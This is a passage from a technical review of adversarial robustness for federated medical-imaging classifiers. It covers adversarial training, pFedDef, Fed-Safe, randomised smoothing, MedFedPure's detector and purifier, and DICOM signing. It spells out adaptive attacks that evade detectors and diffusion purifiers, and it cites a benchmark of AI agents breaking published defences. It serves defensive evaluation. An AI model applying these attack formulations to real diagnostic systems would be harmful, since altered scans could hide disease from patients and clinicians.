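In their university's August 2026 account of the study, Fime and colleagues repeat the claim that a weakness at one site can spread through collaborative training. The four evasion attacks can't show this, because they alter only test images.

FedPer's results are evidence against the claim that aggregation spreads the damage. The encoder was frozen and each client kept its own classifier, so the server had no trained weights to combine. Weak PGD still reduced FedPer's accuracy to less than 1% on every dataset. A better explanation is that the clients shared a publicly available encoder that is easy to fool.

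To test the claim, researchers would train the federated model twice, once with perturbed images at one client and once without, and compare the other clients' accuracy on unaltered scans. The backdoor experiment comes closer to this test because it changes the model through training. It supports a warning about poisoning, which needs different defences from evasion.

### A short reporting checklist

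Carlini and colleagues stress that following a checklist neither guarantees a sound test nor replaces thinking about the particular model. A report on a shared imaging model should still give at least:

- the attacker's goal, the weights the attacker holds and the weights the victim runs;
- the budget and pixel scale, with the number of steps, the step size and the type of start;
- results after doubling the steps, and a curve of accuracy against budget that continues down to guessing;
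- clean accuracy with and without each defence, beside the score of a constant answer;
- the definition of attack success, including which scans count, and the full table of true labels against outputs;
- a separate result for each pair of attacker and victim, with the attacker's own model left out of any average;
- the number of patients as well as images, with a margin of error that allows for several images from one patient;
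- the success rate after saving and reloading the altered files, and what radiologists could see in them;
- the code, the model weights and the output for every scan, so that others can repeat the calculations.

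## Making the shared model harder to fool through training

The two defences that Fime and colleagues tested leave the model's weights alone and act on each image as it arrives. Adversarial training changes the weights instead. The developer alters training scans so that they fool the current model, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them. In symbols, this is a minimum over the weights w of a maximum over the perturbation δ:

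$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an evasion attack. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it, usually with PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered scans. Old perturbations lose their effect as the weights change, so developers have to keep calculating new ones.

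The linear classifier shows why adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered scans. Suppose a bleed covers 100 pixels with a weight of 0.05 each and adds 0.5 to the score. With ε = 0.01, an attacker can reduce that contribution by only 0.01 × 100 × 0.05 = 0.05. Suppose a faint texture also adds 0.3, spread over 10,000 pixels with a weight of 0.01 each. The attacker can reduce the texture's contribution by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0, from 0.3 to −0.7. Adversarial training therefore pushes the model to ignore the texture, even though it helps on unaltered scans.

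### Who makes the perturbed scans

Scans in a federation stay at the hospitals, so the hospitals normally have to perturb them for adversarial training. Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) were the first to try this, in *FAT*. Each client used PGD on its own copy of the model to perturb a share of every batch, trained on the perturbed and clean examples together, and sent its weights to the server for the usual averaging.

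The method worked fairly well when 51 clients held equal parts of CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 70.3% and adversarial accuracy 35.6%, compared with 75.2% and 38.6% for adversarial training on pooled data. A harder test used characters handwritten by 3,500 people, each of whom was a client. Training failed to converge when clients perturbed half or all of their images from the start. It succeeded when they perturbed 10% for the first 200 rounds and 80% after that:

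| Training on handwritten characters | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 82.6% | 0.0% |
| Federated adversarial training | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Adversarial training on pooled data | 82.1% | 37.2% |

Pooled training improved robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy, while federated training lowered clean accuracy by ten points. Differences between clients probably explain much of this gap, although the pooled model also used another optimiser. The adversarial accuracy figures are also too high, since accuracy on this dataset fell by a further 10 to 20% when Zizzo and colleagues attacked with 100 steps and 40 random restarts.

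Small hospitals may struggle with the computing. Ten PGD steps need ten extra gradient calculations for each perturbed scan, so a hospital that perturbs half its scans does 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 times the gradient work of ordinary training. FGSM takes only one step, so the factor is 1.5. *SAFE* (2026), a federated system for brain-computer interfaces, uses FGSM for this reason. But a model that has seen only one-step attacks may still fail against longer ones. Kim and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off beyond five steps and 30% perturbed images. With those settings, the factor would be 2.5.

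A malicious client can also fake robustness. Krum, the aggregation rule that keeps a single client's update, is especially vulnerable. In one experiment by Zizzo's group, malicious clients submitted a model that gave PGD misleading gradients. The resulting digit classifier scored 82.0% under ordinary PGD but 0.29% under an attack that corrected for the misleading gradients. The experiment allowed 24 malicious clients out of 51, far more than a group of hospitals should expect. Still, a federation that relies on adversarial training should test the final model with at least one attack that does not use the model's own gradients.

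### How pFedDef shares the work

Under FedAvg, adversarial training leaves every hospital with identical weights, so an insider can still calculate perturbations against the hardened model. pFedDef, which Kim and colleagues designed to avoid this, adds adversarial training to FedEM, the personalised method in which each client mixes three shared networks. It works as follows:

1. Each hospital k combines the outputs of the three networks in its own proportions, π, which add up to 1.
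2. Every few rounds, it runs PGD on its own mixture to perturb a share F of its training images.
3. It estimates how likely each image is to belong to each of three underlying types of data. It uses these estimates to update its proportions and to decide how much each image should influence each network.
4. The server averages each of the three networks separately and sends them back.

Hospitals with spare computing perturb more images to make up for those that have little. If G is the share of images the federation wants perturbed and R the most a hospital can manage, the method looks for shares that satisfy

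$$\min_{F}\; \sum_{m}\Big|\sum_{k} F_k\, n_k\, \pi_{k,m} - G\sum_{k} n_k\, \pi_{k,m}\Big|, \qquad F_k \le R_k$$

where n is a hospital's number of images and m is the type of data. (The printed formula is ambiguous about the second sum. This version matches the aim that the text describes.)

Suppose three hospitals have 1,000 scans each and aim to perturb 50% of their combined scans of each of two types. Hospitals A and B both have 80% type 1 and 20% type 2, while Hospital C has 10% and 90%. The target is therefore 850 perturbed scans of type 1 and 650 of type 2. Hospital A can perturb only 10% of its scans, so if the others perturb 50%, the totals are 530 of type 1 and 570 of type 2. Raising Hospital B's share to 90% adds 320 scans of type 1 and 80 of type 2, which meets both targets exactly. The same increase at Hospital C would add only 40 scans of type 1. A less-equipped hospital thus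 benefits from a better-equipped partner if their patients are similar.

The table compares pFedDef with federated adversarial training based on FedAvg and with adversarial training at each client alone:

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy against insiders | Adversarial accuracy against outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, federated | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, each client alone | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
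| CIFAR-10, pFedDef | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| CelebA, federated | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| CelebA, each client alone | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| CelebA, pFedDef | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

pFedDef raised adversarial accuracy against insiders by 60% on CIFAR-10 and nearly doubled it on CelebA. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 14 points lower than that of federated adversarial training and 27 points lower than that of undefended FedAvg. On CelebA, its clean accuracy was no lower than that of either method. Federated adversarial training did better against outsiders on both datasets, so pFedDef is the better choice only if the federation is mainly worried about attacks by its own members.

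Much of the benefit may be achievable with fewer resources. When clients continued training the ordinary adversarially trained model on their own data, its resistance to attacks by insiders rose to about the level of pFedDef, though its accuracy on clean data eventually fell.

pFedDef also hides less than it seems to. Every client receives all three networks, so if hospitals run them as the server returns them, an insider lacks only the victim's proportions. With three networks that is two unknown numbers, because the third follows from the other two. Kim and colleagues tested attacks that combined perturbations from up to three clients, and pFedDef resisted them. A tester should go further and attack each hospital with its exact proportions, since an insider could try many combinations or learn them from the messages that coordinate the work.

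### Do personalised models resist attacks or invite them?

Fime and colleagues appear to contradict these results. They conclude that personalisation and local normalisation make models more sensitive to attack, and FedPer and FedBN collapsed under weak PGD.

Kim's group transferred perturbations from one client's model to another's, whereas the attacker in the medical study has the weights of the client under attack. Private layers protect a hospital by keeping information from the attacker, so a personalised model can resist attacks from other hospitals and still fail completely against someone who has stolen its weights.

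Even as a direct test, the study is weak evidence that personalisation does harm. FedProx also collapsed, although it gives every client the same model, and FedAvg's apparent resistance on OrganAMNIST is doubtful. The ranking also reversed when the researchers trained the whole network instead of freezing the encoder. FedBN and FedPer then kept more than 90% accuracy under weak PGD, compared with about 5% for FedAvg. Those high figures are also doubtful, but a finding that reverses with the training setup can't support a general rule about personalisation.

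Which part of the model is private also matters. FedPer clients in this study kept only a small classifier private, so a perturbation that badly distorts the shared encoder's output would probably fool other clients' classifiers too. This kind of personalisation might therefore do poorly even in a transfer test. To find out for a particular federation, the tester can run both tests on the same models, attacking each hospital's model first with perturbations computed from its own weights and then with perturbations computed from every other hospital's.

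### Privacy noise as a defence

*Fed-Safe* (Darzi, Sijtsema and van Ooijen, 2023) moves adversarial training from the hospitals to the server, partly because of privacy concerns. It cites an earlier experiment in which adversarial training made attacks that recover training data about ten times as effective. Each hospital limits the size of its model's weights and adds noise to them before uploading. After the last round, the server perturbs a set of images using the shared model, retrains the model on them and adds separate Gaussian noise to each hospital's copy, which should make attacks transfer less well between copies.

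This spares small hospitals the extra computing, but the server needs images to train on. The paper's text mentions synthetic samples, while its algorithm uses the clients' own data. A hospital would need to know which kind the server uses, because sending it real scans would defeat the purpose of federated learning.

The experiments used three clients and the same kinds of brain MRI and pathology images as the group's attack studies. The table shows attack success rates at the largest step size, 0.05, where lower is better. The first figure is the attacker's success on its own model and the second is the average:

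| Images | Ordinary adversarial training | Fed-Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 3% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Brain MRI (apparently meningioma) | 46% / 27% | 41% / 15% |
| Pathology | 54% / 32% | 65% / 34% |

Fed-Safe helped on MRI and did worse on pathology. Darzi and colleagues write that it lowered the attacker's success by up to 8% on its own model and up to 27% on average, but the largest drops in their table at any step size are 5 and 12 points, respectively.

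The glioma result is too good to accept without the clean accuracy, which the paper doesn't report for the defended models. A model that gives every scan the same label would also show 0% attack success. The MRI result with privacy noise is suspicious for the same reason. Attack success stayed at 0.31% to 0.32% while the attack budget rose sevenfold, from 0.01 to 0.07, although a working model should have become easier to fool. Without the clean accuracy, Fed-Safe is worth testing but not yet a demonstrated defence.

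### Weakening parts of the image

Xiong and colleagues combine adversarial training with a filter at the model's input. The filter uses singular value decomposition, which writes an image as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column u and one row v, ordered by strength σ. A learned mask then multiplies each strength by a number m:

$$x = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \tilde{x} = \sum_i m_i\, \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}$$

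Each client learns its mask and weights together, giving equal importance to clean and PGD-perturbed images and keeping the FedProx penalty. The aim is to weaken the patterns that attacks exploit. For a 32 × 32 image, only 32 numbers in the mask have an effect. The patterns differ from image to image, so the mask can't learn to suppress a particular texture. It can only adjust patterns according to their rank in strength, for example by giving less weight to the twentieth strongest. A small, faint lesion in a scan might contribute mostly to weak patterns, so an obvious check is whether the mask causes missed lesions.

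The table gives results for the larger of the two networks, using whichever of four attacks did most damage. "Alike" means that clients had the same mix of labels:

| Images and clients | Clean, adversarial training only | Clean, with mask | Attacked, adversarial training only | Attacked, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, alike | 86.0% | 86.4% | 78.2% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10, unlike | 74.5% | 77.5% | 45.7% | 54.1% |
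| SVHN, alike | 95.7% | 95.5% | 54.9% | 56.5% |
| SVHN, unlike | 90.8% | 92.0% | 23.2% | 25.0% |

The mask helped most on CIFAR-10 when clients had different data. There, it raised the smaller network's adversarial accuracy by about five points but lowered its clean accuracy by 2.6 points. Differences between clients had a much larger effect than the mask, cutting adversarial accuracy by about 30 points on both datasets. Hospitals with different patients can therefore expect less from adversarial training than studies with evenly divided data suggest.

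These figures don't apply to hospitals that all run the same final weights, because the attacks were made using another client's model. At the same budget of 8/255, Zizzo's group measured only 35.6% on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with the exact weights. The networks differed, but such a large gap suggests that much of the apparent robustness arises because the attacks transfer poorly between models. A tester should attack the model and its mask together, using the victim's own copy of both.

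### Recent work on medical images

Few medical studies from 2025 and 2026 have trained a federated model on perturbed images. *Novel Methods for Catheter and Guidewire Segmentation in X-ray Fluoroscopy* (Kongtongvattana, 2026) did so for models that outline thin instruments in live X-ray images. After 25 rounds, the overlap between predicted and true outlines on animal images was 43.9% with its method, FedPGD, and 32.9% with FedAvg. By round 50, the gain had shrunk to 1.9 points.

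These results are on unaltered images, so they show faster learning but don't measure resistance to attacks. FedPGD may not train on adversarial images in the usual sense. It first alters each image in five steps that change the local model's output, then in 25 steps that reduce the shared model's error. With steps of 0.005 and a total change limited to 0.01, the second stage has more than enough steps to undo the first.

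Studies of single models suggest what a hospital could do in its local training. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, combined adversarial training with varied training images. They report that on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound, this gave better robustness than six other methods and kept clean accuracy high. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, report a less favourable trade-off on skin lesions. Adversarial training cut successful evasion attacks by 58%, but lowered clean accuracy by 12% and took 1.8 times as long. They give no perturbation budget, so nobody can compare the 58% with other results.

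### What a certificate guarantees

All the figures so far depend on the attacks that researchers happened to try. A certificate holds for every perturbation up to a stated size, including those from attacks that nobody has invented. The most widely used method is randomised smoothing, in which the hospital adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a scan and averages the model's outputs. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, give the certified radius as

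$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here σ is now the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the average probabilities of the top label and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. No perturbation with an L2 size below R can change the smoothed model's label, even if the attacker has all the weights. The label may still be wrong, since a certificate guarantees only that it will not change. The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, so the hospital must use that model for diagnosis.

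The certified radius is small for medical images. The standard procedure estimates p_A from 100,000 noisy copies and allows a 0.1% chance that the certificate is false. Even if all the copies agree, it can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ, which is 1.9 when σ = 0.5. A change of 0.01 to every pixel of a 224 × 224 greyscale scan has an L2 size of 2.24, so the certificate would not cover the budget in the ten hospitals' threat model. Noise with σ = 0.5 would also hide most lesions when pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the model takes 10 milliseconds per copy, each certificate takes about 17 minutes.

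Smoothing does suit federated training in one respect, because clients can train on images with random noise and don't have to calculate attacks. Alfarra and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 at random among 4, 10 or 20 clients and used a related method to certify the models against small rotations. Local training could be sufficient with four clients, but federated training improved certified robustness by more than 20% with 10 or 20. They also found that clients could train an ordinary shared model and then make it robust with a short period of local training on noisy or rotated images. *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) reports that federated models reached certified robustness similar to centralised ones, and that differences between clients' data had little effect. None of these results come from medical images, and certificates for federated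 diagnostic models appear to be untested.

### Choosing a method

Clean accuracy should come first, because every patient bears its loss, while only those whose scans someone attacks can gain. If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by c and raises adversarial accuracy by a, it reduces the total number of errors only when the share of attacked scans, q, satisfies

$$q > \frac{c}{a+c}$$

For the handwritten characters, the training lowered accuracy on clean images by 10.3 points (c) and raised it on attacked images by 33.7 points (a), so the share of images attacked (q) would have to exceed 23% for overall accuracy to improve. If one scan in 1,000 were attacked, the same gain would justify a loss of only about 0.03 points. A hospital might count an attacked error as ten times worse, because an attacker can choose the patient and the most harmful mistake, but that would raise the acceptable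 loss to only 0.3 points. With no documented attack so far, a ten-point loss is very hard to defend for a model whose scans a radiologist also reads in full.

The CelebA results show that the loss is not inevitable. Developers can try to limit it by training at the budget in the threat model and no higher. They should set the largest acceptable loss before training begins and measure it separately for serious disease, since the model can miss more tumours even when the average is unchanged.

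If some method stays within that limit, the choice depends on the federation:

| Federation | Method to try first | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| A few hospitals, each with plenty of scans | Adversarial training at each hospital alone | Whether clean accuracy matches the shared model's |
| About ten hospitals with similar patients | Federated adversarial training, then a little local training | Attacks with the victim's exact weights |
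| Ten or more hospitals with different patients | pFedDef, or an ordinary shared model that each hospital then hardens locally | Clean accuracy at the smallest hospitals |
| Any federation that can't give up clean accuracy | Ordinary training | Whether a radiologist reads every scan in full |

The ten hospitals in the example could start with the second row. They would train one model with FedAvg and another with scans perturbed at a budget of 0.01, initially using 10% of each batch and five PGD steps. If the second model misses more gliomas on unaltered scans than the agreed limit allows, they should keep the first.

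## Detecting and cleaning altered scans before diagnosis

A hospital that keeps the ordinary model can still try to catch an altered scan before the model analyses it. A detector gives each scan a suspicion score, and purification tries to remove any perturbation from suspicious scans. MedFedPure, which Karami and colleagues published in November 2025, does both at each hospital. On brain MRI it reached 87.33% adversarial accuracy, compared with 49.50% for pFedDef, which combines personalised models with adversarial training. Purification may account for less than half of that gain, and the researchers did not test the system against an attacker who knows how it works.

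### How MedFedPure handles a scan

The main experiment used Br35H, a public set of 3,000 brain MRI scans labelled as tumour or healthy. The detector is a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. It divides each scan into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and in training it hides about three quarters of them and predicts their contents from the rest. Karami and colleagues trained it only on unaltered scans, expecting it to reconstruct altered ones less accurately. The suspicion score is the average reconstruction error:

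$$s(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\|x_p - \hat{x}_p\|^2$$

Here P is the number of patches, x_p holds the pixel values in patch p, and x̂_p is the network's reconstruction of them.

The system then flags the scans with the highest 18% of scores. A hospital can't rank today's scan against scans that haven't arrived yet, so it would have to use earlier scans to set a fixed score cutoff that would flag about the same share.

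Flagged scans go to a diffusion model, which first adds random noise z:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;z$$

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 over 1,000 steps, so a larger t means more noise and less of the original scan. A second network estimates the noise, ẑ, and removes it one step at a time. The average result of each step is

$$\mu_t = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\hat{z}(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}$$

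where β_t is the variance of the noise that belongs to step t, and c_t, which equals β_t divided by √(1 − ᾱ_t), sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. The noise should drown the perturbation, and the network, having learned what unaltered scans look like, should rebuild the scan without it. Scans with higher suspicion scores get more steps, although the paper gives no formula for how many.

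The scan, purified or not, finally goes to a personalised classifier made of three ResNet-18 networks. A small attention network sets the weight of each one for that scan.

The attack was PGD with seven steps of 0.003 and a budget of 0.015 per pixel. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of scans if the test set held 600, a fifth of the dataset:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
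|---|---|---|
| pFedDef | 98.33% (590 scans) | 49.50% (297 scans) |
| MedFedPure | 97.67% (586 scans) | 87.33% (524 scans) |

### How much of the gain comes from purification?

MedFedPure classified 227 more attacked scans correctly than pFedDef did. If the 18% applies to the attacked test set, the detector flagged 108 scans, so purification can explain at most 108 of the additional correct results, leaving at least 119 unexplained. The classifier must then have labeled at least 416 attacked scans (69%) correctly without purification, far more than pFedDef's 297.

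The gap is wider on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where the system flagged only 5% of images but adversarial accuracy rose 64 points, from 14.28% to 77.98%.

The 18% may mean something else. If the researchers ranked attacked and unaltered scans together, the detector could have flagged at most 216 attacked scans, 11 too few for purification to explain the whole gain. If they set the threshold using only unaltered scans, many more attacked scans could have exceeded it, and purification could explain the whole gain. But a hospital using that threshold would purify nearly one in five unaltered scans.

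The paper doesn't settle the matter, because it reports neither the detector's hit rate nor an ablation, in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure again. The 49.50% comes from a different method with a different classifier, so it isn't MedFedPure's score with purification switched off.

That classifier may well explain the rest of the gain. On CIFAR-10, MedFedPure's clean accuracy was 88.11% and pFedDef's was 68.64%. Purifying 5% of the images can't add 19 points of clean accuracy, so MedFedPure's classifier must be better. It started from weights trained on a large set of photographs, which would give it an advantage if the pFedDef models didn't start from similar weights.

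The attack may also have been too weak. The paper's PGD formula uses the gradient of the classifier and doesn't mention the detector or the purifier. If the researchers left those out of the attack, they optimised the perturbation against the classifier alone but tested it on the classifier combined with both defences.

ME-Net, an older defence, shows why an ablation matters. It deletes random pixels from an image and fills them in before classification. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reduced ME-Net's accuracy from 35% to 15% by averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step. They then removed the filling-in step, attacked the classifier again, and could not get its accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining robustness had come from training on damaged images rather than from repairing them at inference time.

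A tester should attack MedFedPure's classifier first with no scans purified, then with a random 18% purified, then with only the scans the detector flags purified, and finally with all scans purified. Adding the same detector and purifier to pFedDef would complete the comparison.

A second table in the paper repeats six rows of CIFAR-10 results from Kim and colleagues, including pFedDef's adversarial accuracy of 48%, and sets MedFedPure's 69.13% beside them. Karami and colleagues write that they replicated the original configuration exactly, but they state an L2 budget of 0.1 instead of 4.5 and had 10 clients instead of 40. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 0.1 changes each value by less than half a grey level, so withstanding an attack that small would be almost no evidence of robustness.

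The researchers may have simply mislabeled the per-pixel limit, since both papers used ten steps of 0.01, which can change a pixel by at most 0.1. Until they clarify the setting, the 21-point advantage in that table is not usable evidence.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Karami and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker with copies of the detector and purifier has two ways to succeed. One is to keep the suspicion score below the threshold τ, so that purification never starts:

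$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x+\delta)\le\tau$$

The other is to accept the flag and look for a perturbation that survives purification. The purifier P_z adds different noise z on every run, so the attacker averages over many runs:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\ell\big(f(P_z(x+\delta)),y\big)\Big]$$

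An attacker may not find it hard to stay below the threshold. If the autoencoder is typically wrong by 0.05 per pixel on an unaltered scan, the score, which is the squared error, is 0.0025. A perturbation of 0.015 per pixel that is unrelated to those errors adds 0.015² = 0.000225, raising the score by 9%. The score could easily vary more than that between patients. The perturbation may also disturb the reconstruction and raise the score further, but an adaptive attacker would avoid changes that do this.

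Several of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke tried to detect altered images. One of them added noise to an image and checked whether the classifier's scores shifted suspiciously. Its designers reported catching 71.4% of attacks. The new attack made the classifier's scores for the altered image resemble those for a genuine image of another class, and kept them stable under noise. It always fooled the classifier, and the detector never caught it. Another detector's catch rate fell to 0%. Nearly all 13 research teams had tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to defeat their own defence, so a defence that withstands such a test may still fail against a better attack.

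Purifiers have done little better. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) retested two of them, DiffPure and GDMP. Some earlier tests had calculated gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged. Lee and Kim calculated gradients through the purification itself, using fewer denoising steps when the full process needed too much memory.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, went further and attacked purifiers they treated as secret. They built each perturbation on a simple three-step purifier, then tested it on eight others. The attacker did have access to the classifier behind the purifier, as an insider in a FedAvg federation would. One of the eight purifiers was SSNI (*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, 2025), which, like MedFedPure,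 sets the amount of noise separately for each image.

| Purifier and source | Budget | Adversarial accuracy, weaker attack | Adversarial accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, Lee and Kim | 8/255 | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP, Lee and Kim | 8/255 | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DiffPure, Wang and colleagues | 4/255 | 94.0% | 36.4% |
| SSNI, Wang and colleagues | 4/255 | 93.8% | 8.8% |

A hospital therefore can't rely on keeping its purifier secret. MedFedPure's insiders might not even need a substitute, because the paper trains one detector and one diffusion model per dataset and describes no way for hospitals to train their own. If hospitals did train their own, those with few scans might get poor purifiers, and a borrowed one could work less well. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), DiffPure's adversarial accuracy fell from 89.45% to 69.0% when researchers applied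 a purifier trained on CIFAR-10 to the related CIFAR-100. Part of that drop may be because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many labels.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) criticises tests that purify each altered image only once. Its own tests typically count an attack as successful if any of ten purifications leads to an error, and under this rule adversarial accuracy fell below 17.19%. The rule is harsh for a hospital, where software usually processes a scan once. An altered scan that fools the model on 10% of runs would fool it at least once in ten runs 65% of the time. The average failure rate over many runs would be a fairer measure.

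Their other attack is more worrying for MRI. It changes neighbouring pixels together, much as uneven brightness from a scanner does. It reduced adversarial accuracy to about zero, even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% adversarial accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers under the same kind of attack, although the purifier it proposes did better.

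Randomness seems to explain much of the protection in earlier tests. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that diffusion-based purification mainly makes it hard for an attacker to find an effective perturbation, and is poor at removing one that the attacker does find.

All of these experiments used photographs, and none attacked MedFedPure. Its reported figures could hold up in a proper test, but 87.33% should count as an upper limit until somebody runs one. The computing time required only partly excuses the lack of such a test. *Keep It Real* (2025) used two high-end graphics processors for two days to attack 64 images, and reported a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%. But the substitute method that Wang and colleagues used took 2.3 minutes per image, or about 23 hours for 600 scans.

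Attackers may also need less expertise than before. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how often AI agents can break published defences without human help. The strongest group of agents broke 37% of real defences, and the best single model named in the paper, Claude Opus 4, broke 30%. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the share is probably higher now.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose someone has altered one scan in 10,000, and a detector catches 95% of altered scans and wrongly flags 5% of unaltered ones. Write q for the share of altered scans, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The chance that a flagged scan is really altered is

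$$P(\text{altered}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{qd}{qd+(1-q)f} = \frac{0.000095}{0.000095+0.049995} \approx 0.0019$$

If one scan in 10,000 were altered, the detector would raise about 500 false alarms and 0.95 real ones per 10,000 scans, so about 1 alarm in 500 would be real. A department that reads 200 scans a day would get about ten alarms a day and a real one roughly every two months. If the detector flagged 18% of scans, as on Br35H, only about 1 alarm in 1,900 would be real. The rate of one in 10,000 is invented for this example, and the true rate may be far lower.

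A detector that flags a fixed share of scans raises the same number of alarms on a day with no attacks as on a day with many. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar anatomy best, so it will probably raise more false alarms for people with implants, previous surgery or rare tumours, and for everyone scanned on a new machine.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be real. Showing such a rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 unaltered scans with no false alarms, ten times as many scans as Br35H contains.

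Purifying unaltered scans also causes errors. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the classifier classified every unaltered photograph correctly before purification, but misclassified 4.8% of them after purification with DiffPure and 2.2% with SSNI. If those rates held for MRI, a hospital that purified 18% of 10,000 scans would introduce 40 to 86 new errors to counter one attack.

### Could purification erase a small lesion?

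A purifier has to discard a faint pattern that an attacker added while keeping any faint pattern that disease has caused. The noise can't tell them apart. Take a lesion of 5 × 5 pixels that is 0.1 brighter than an even background, on a scale of 0 to 1. With MedFedPure's noise schedule, the table shows how often an ideal reader, who knew exactly where to look, would still be wrong about whether the noisy scan contained the lesion:

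| Noising steps, out of 1,000 | Standard deviation of the noise | Ideal reader's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | Almost none |
| 30 | 0.11 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.32 | 23% |

After 100 steps, much of the evidence for the lesion is gone, and the network must fill in the missing detail using patterns from its training scans. If most of those scans were healthy, it may well generate healthy tissue where the lesion was.

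Adding less noise preserves more of the lesion, but it helps preserve the attack even more. The lesion has an L2 size of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, while a perturbation that changes every pixel of a 224 × 224 scan by 0.015 has an L2 size of 3.4. The noise therefore hides the lesion long before it hides the attack pattern as a whole. Purification can work only if the network has learned to distinguish lesions, which belong in a scan, from attack patterns, which do not.

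Experiments on photographs show a similar trade-off. Lee and Kim found that clean accuracy fell steadily as they added more noising steps, and *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that a moderate number gave the best robustness. MedFedPure's high clean accuracy on Br35H is weak evidence that purification preserves small lesions, because each scan was labelled only as tumour or healthy, and most unaltered scans may never have reached the purifier.

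To measure how often purification erases real lesions, a tester can purify unaltered scans with known lesions at each depth the system allows, then compare how many lesions the model finds before and after, grouped by size and contrast. The tester should also purify healthy scans, since a purifier could add false lesions. Radiologists should check the purified copies too, because a classifier may still label a scan "tumour" after a second, smaller tumour has been erased.

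### What to do with a flagged scan

The radiologist should always read the original scan, because a purified copy is partly estimated by a network. The copy should serve only as input for the diagnostic model. Since a wrong output can sway the radiologist, the software should hide the model's result for a flagged scan until the radiologist has reached a conclusion, or withhold it altogether.

Staff can narrow down the alarms by running the model on each flagged scan before and after purification and keeping only those whose label changes. If purification changed the label on 2.2% to 4.8% of unaltered scans, the 500 false alarms from the 5% rate above would shrink to between 11 and 24, few enough for staff to ask the sending hospital for another copy of each scan. An adaptive attacker can defeat this check by making both versions give the same wrong label, so matching labels don't prove that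 a scan is genuine.

Flagging a scan must not delay the patient's care. In triage, the simplest rule is to treat a flagged scan as urgent, because the model's "not urgent" label can no longer be trusted. In the earlier queue example, adding another 5% of scans to the urgent group would lengthen the wait for urgent scans by less than half a minute. If the model normally issues reports without a radiologist, every flagged scan should go to a radiologist.

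Neither detection nor purification helps when an attacker has replaced a tumour with realistic healthy tissue. The detector may find nothing unusual, and the purifier cannot restore the tumour because the scan no longer contains it.

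## Protecting the scan, the model copies and the record of testing

A cryptographic check can detect that a scan has changed when an attacker erases a tumour, even if a radiologist, a detector and the diagnostic model would all miss it, because the check compares the file with the scanner's original rather than judging how the image looks. It works equally well against faint noise and attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only if the attacker alters the file after the protection begins.

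### Signing a scan

A digital signature starts with a hash, a short number that software calculates from a file. Changing one pixel by one grey level produces a completely different hash. The scanner encrypts the hash with a private key and stores the result in the file. Hospital B can decrypt it with the matching public key, recalculate the hash from the pixels and compare the two. If an employee at Hospital A has altered the scan since the scanner signed it, the hashes differ. Hospital B then knows that somebody changed the file, but not who changed it or which part of the image they altered.

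The DICOM format supports digital signatures but does not require them. The "creator" signature defined in DICOM (2024) can be used throughout an image's lifetime to check that its pixels have not changed since it was made. But because signing is optional, an attacker can delete the signature, and the file will look like one from a scanner that never signs. Hospital B therefore needs a list of the scanners that sign, and should treat any unsigned scan from them as suspect.

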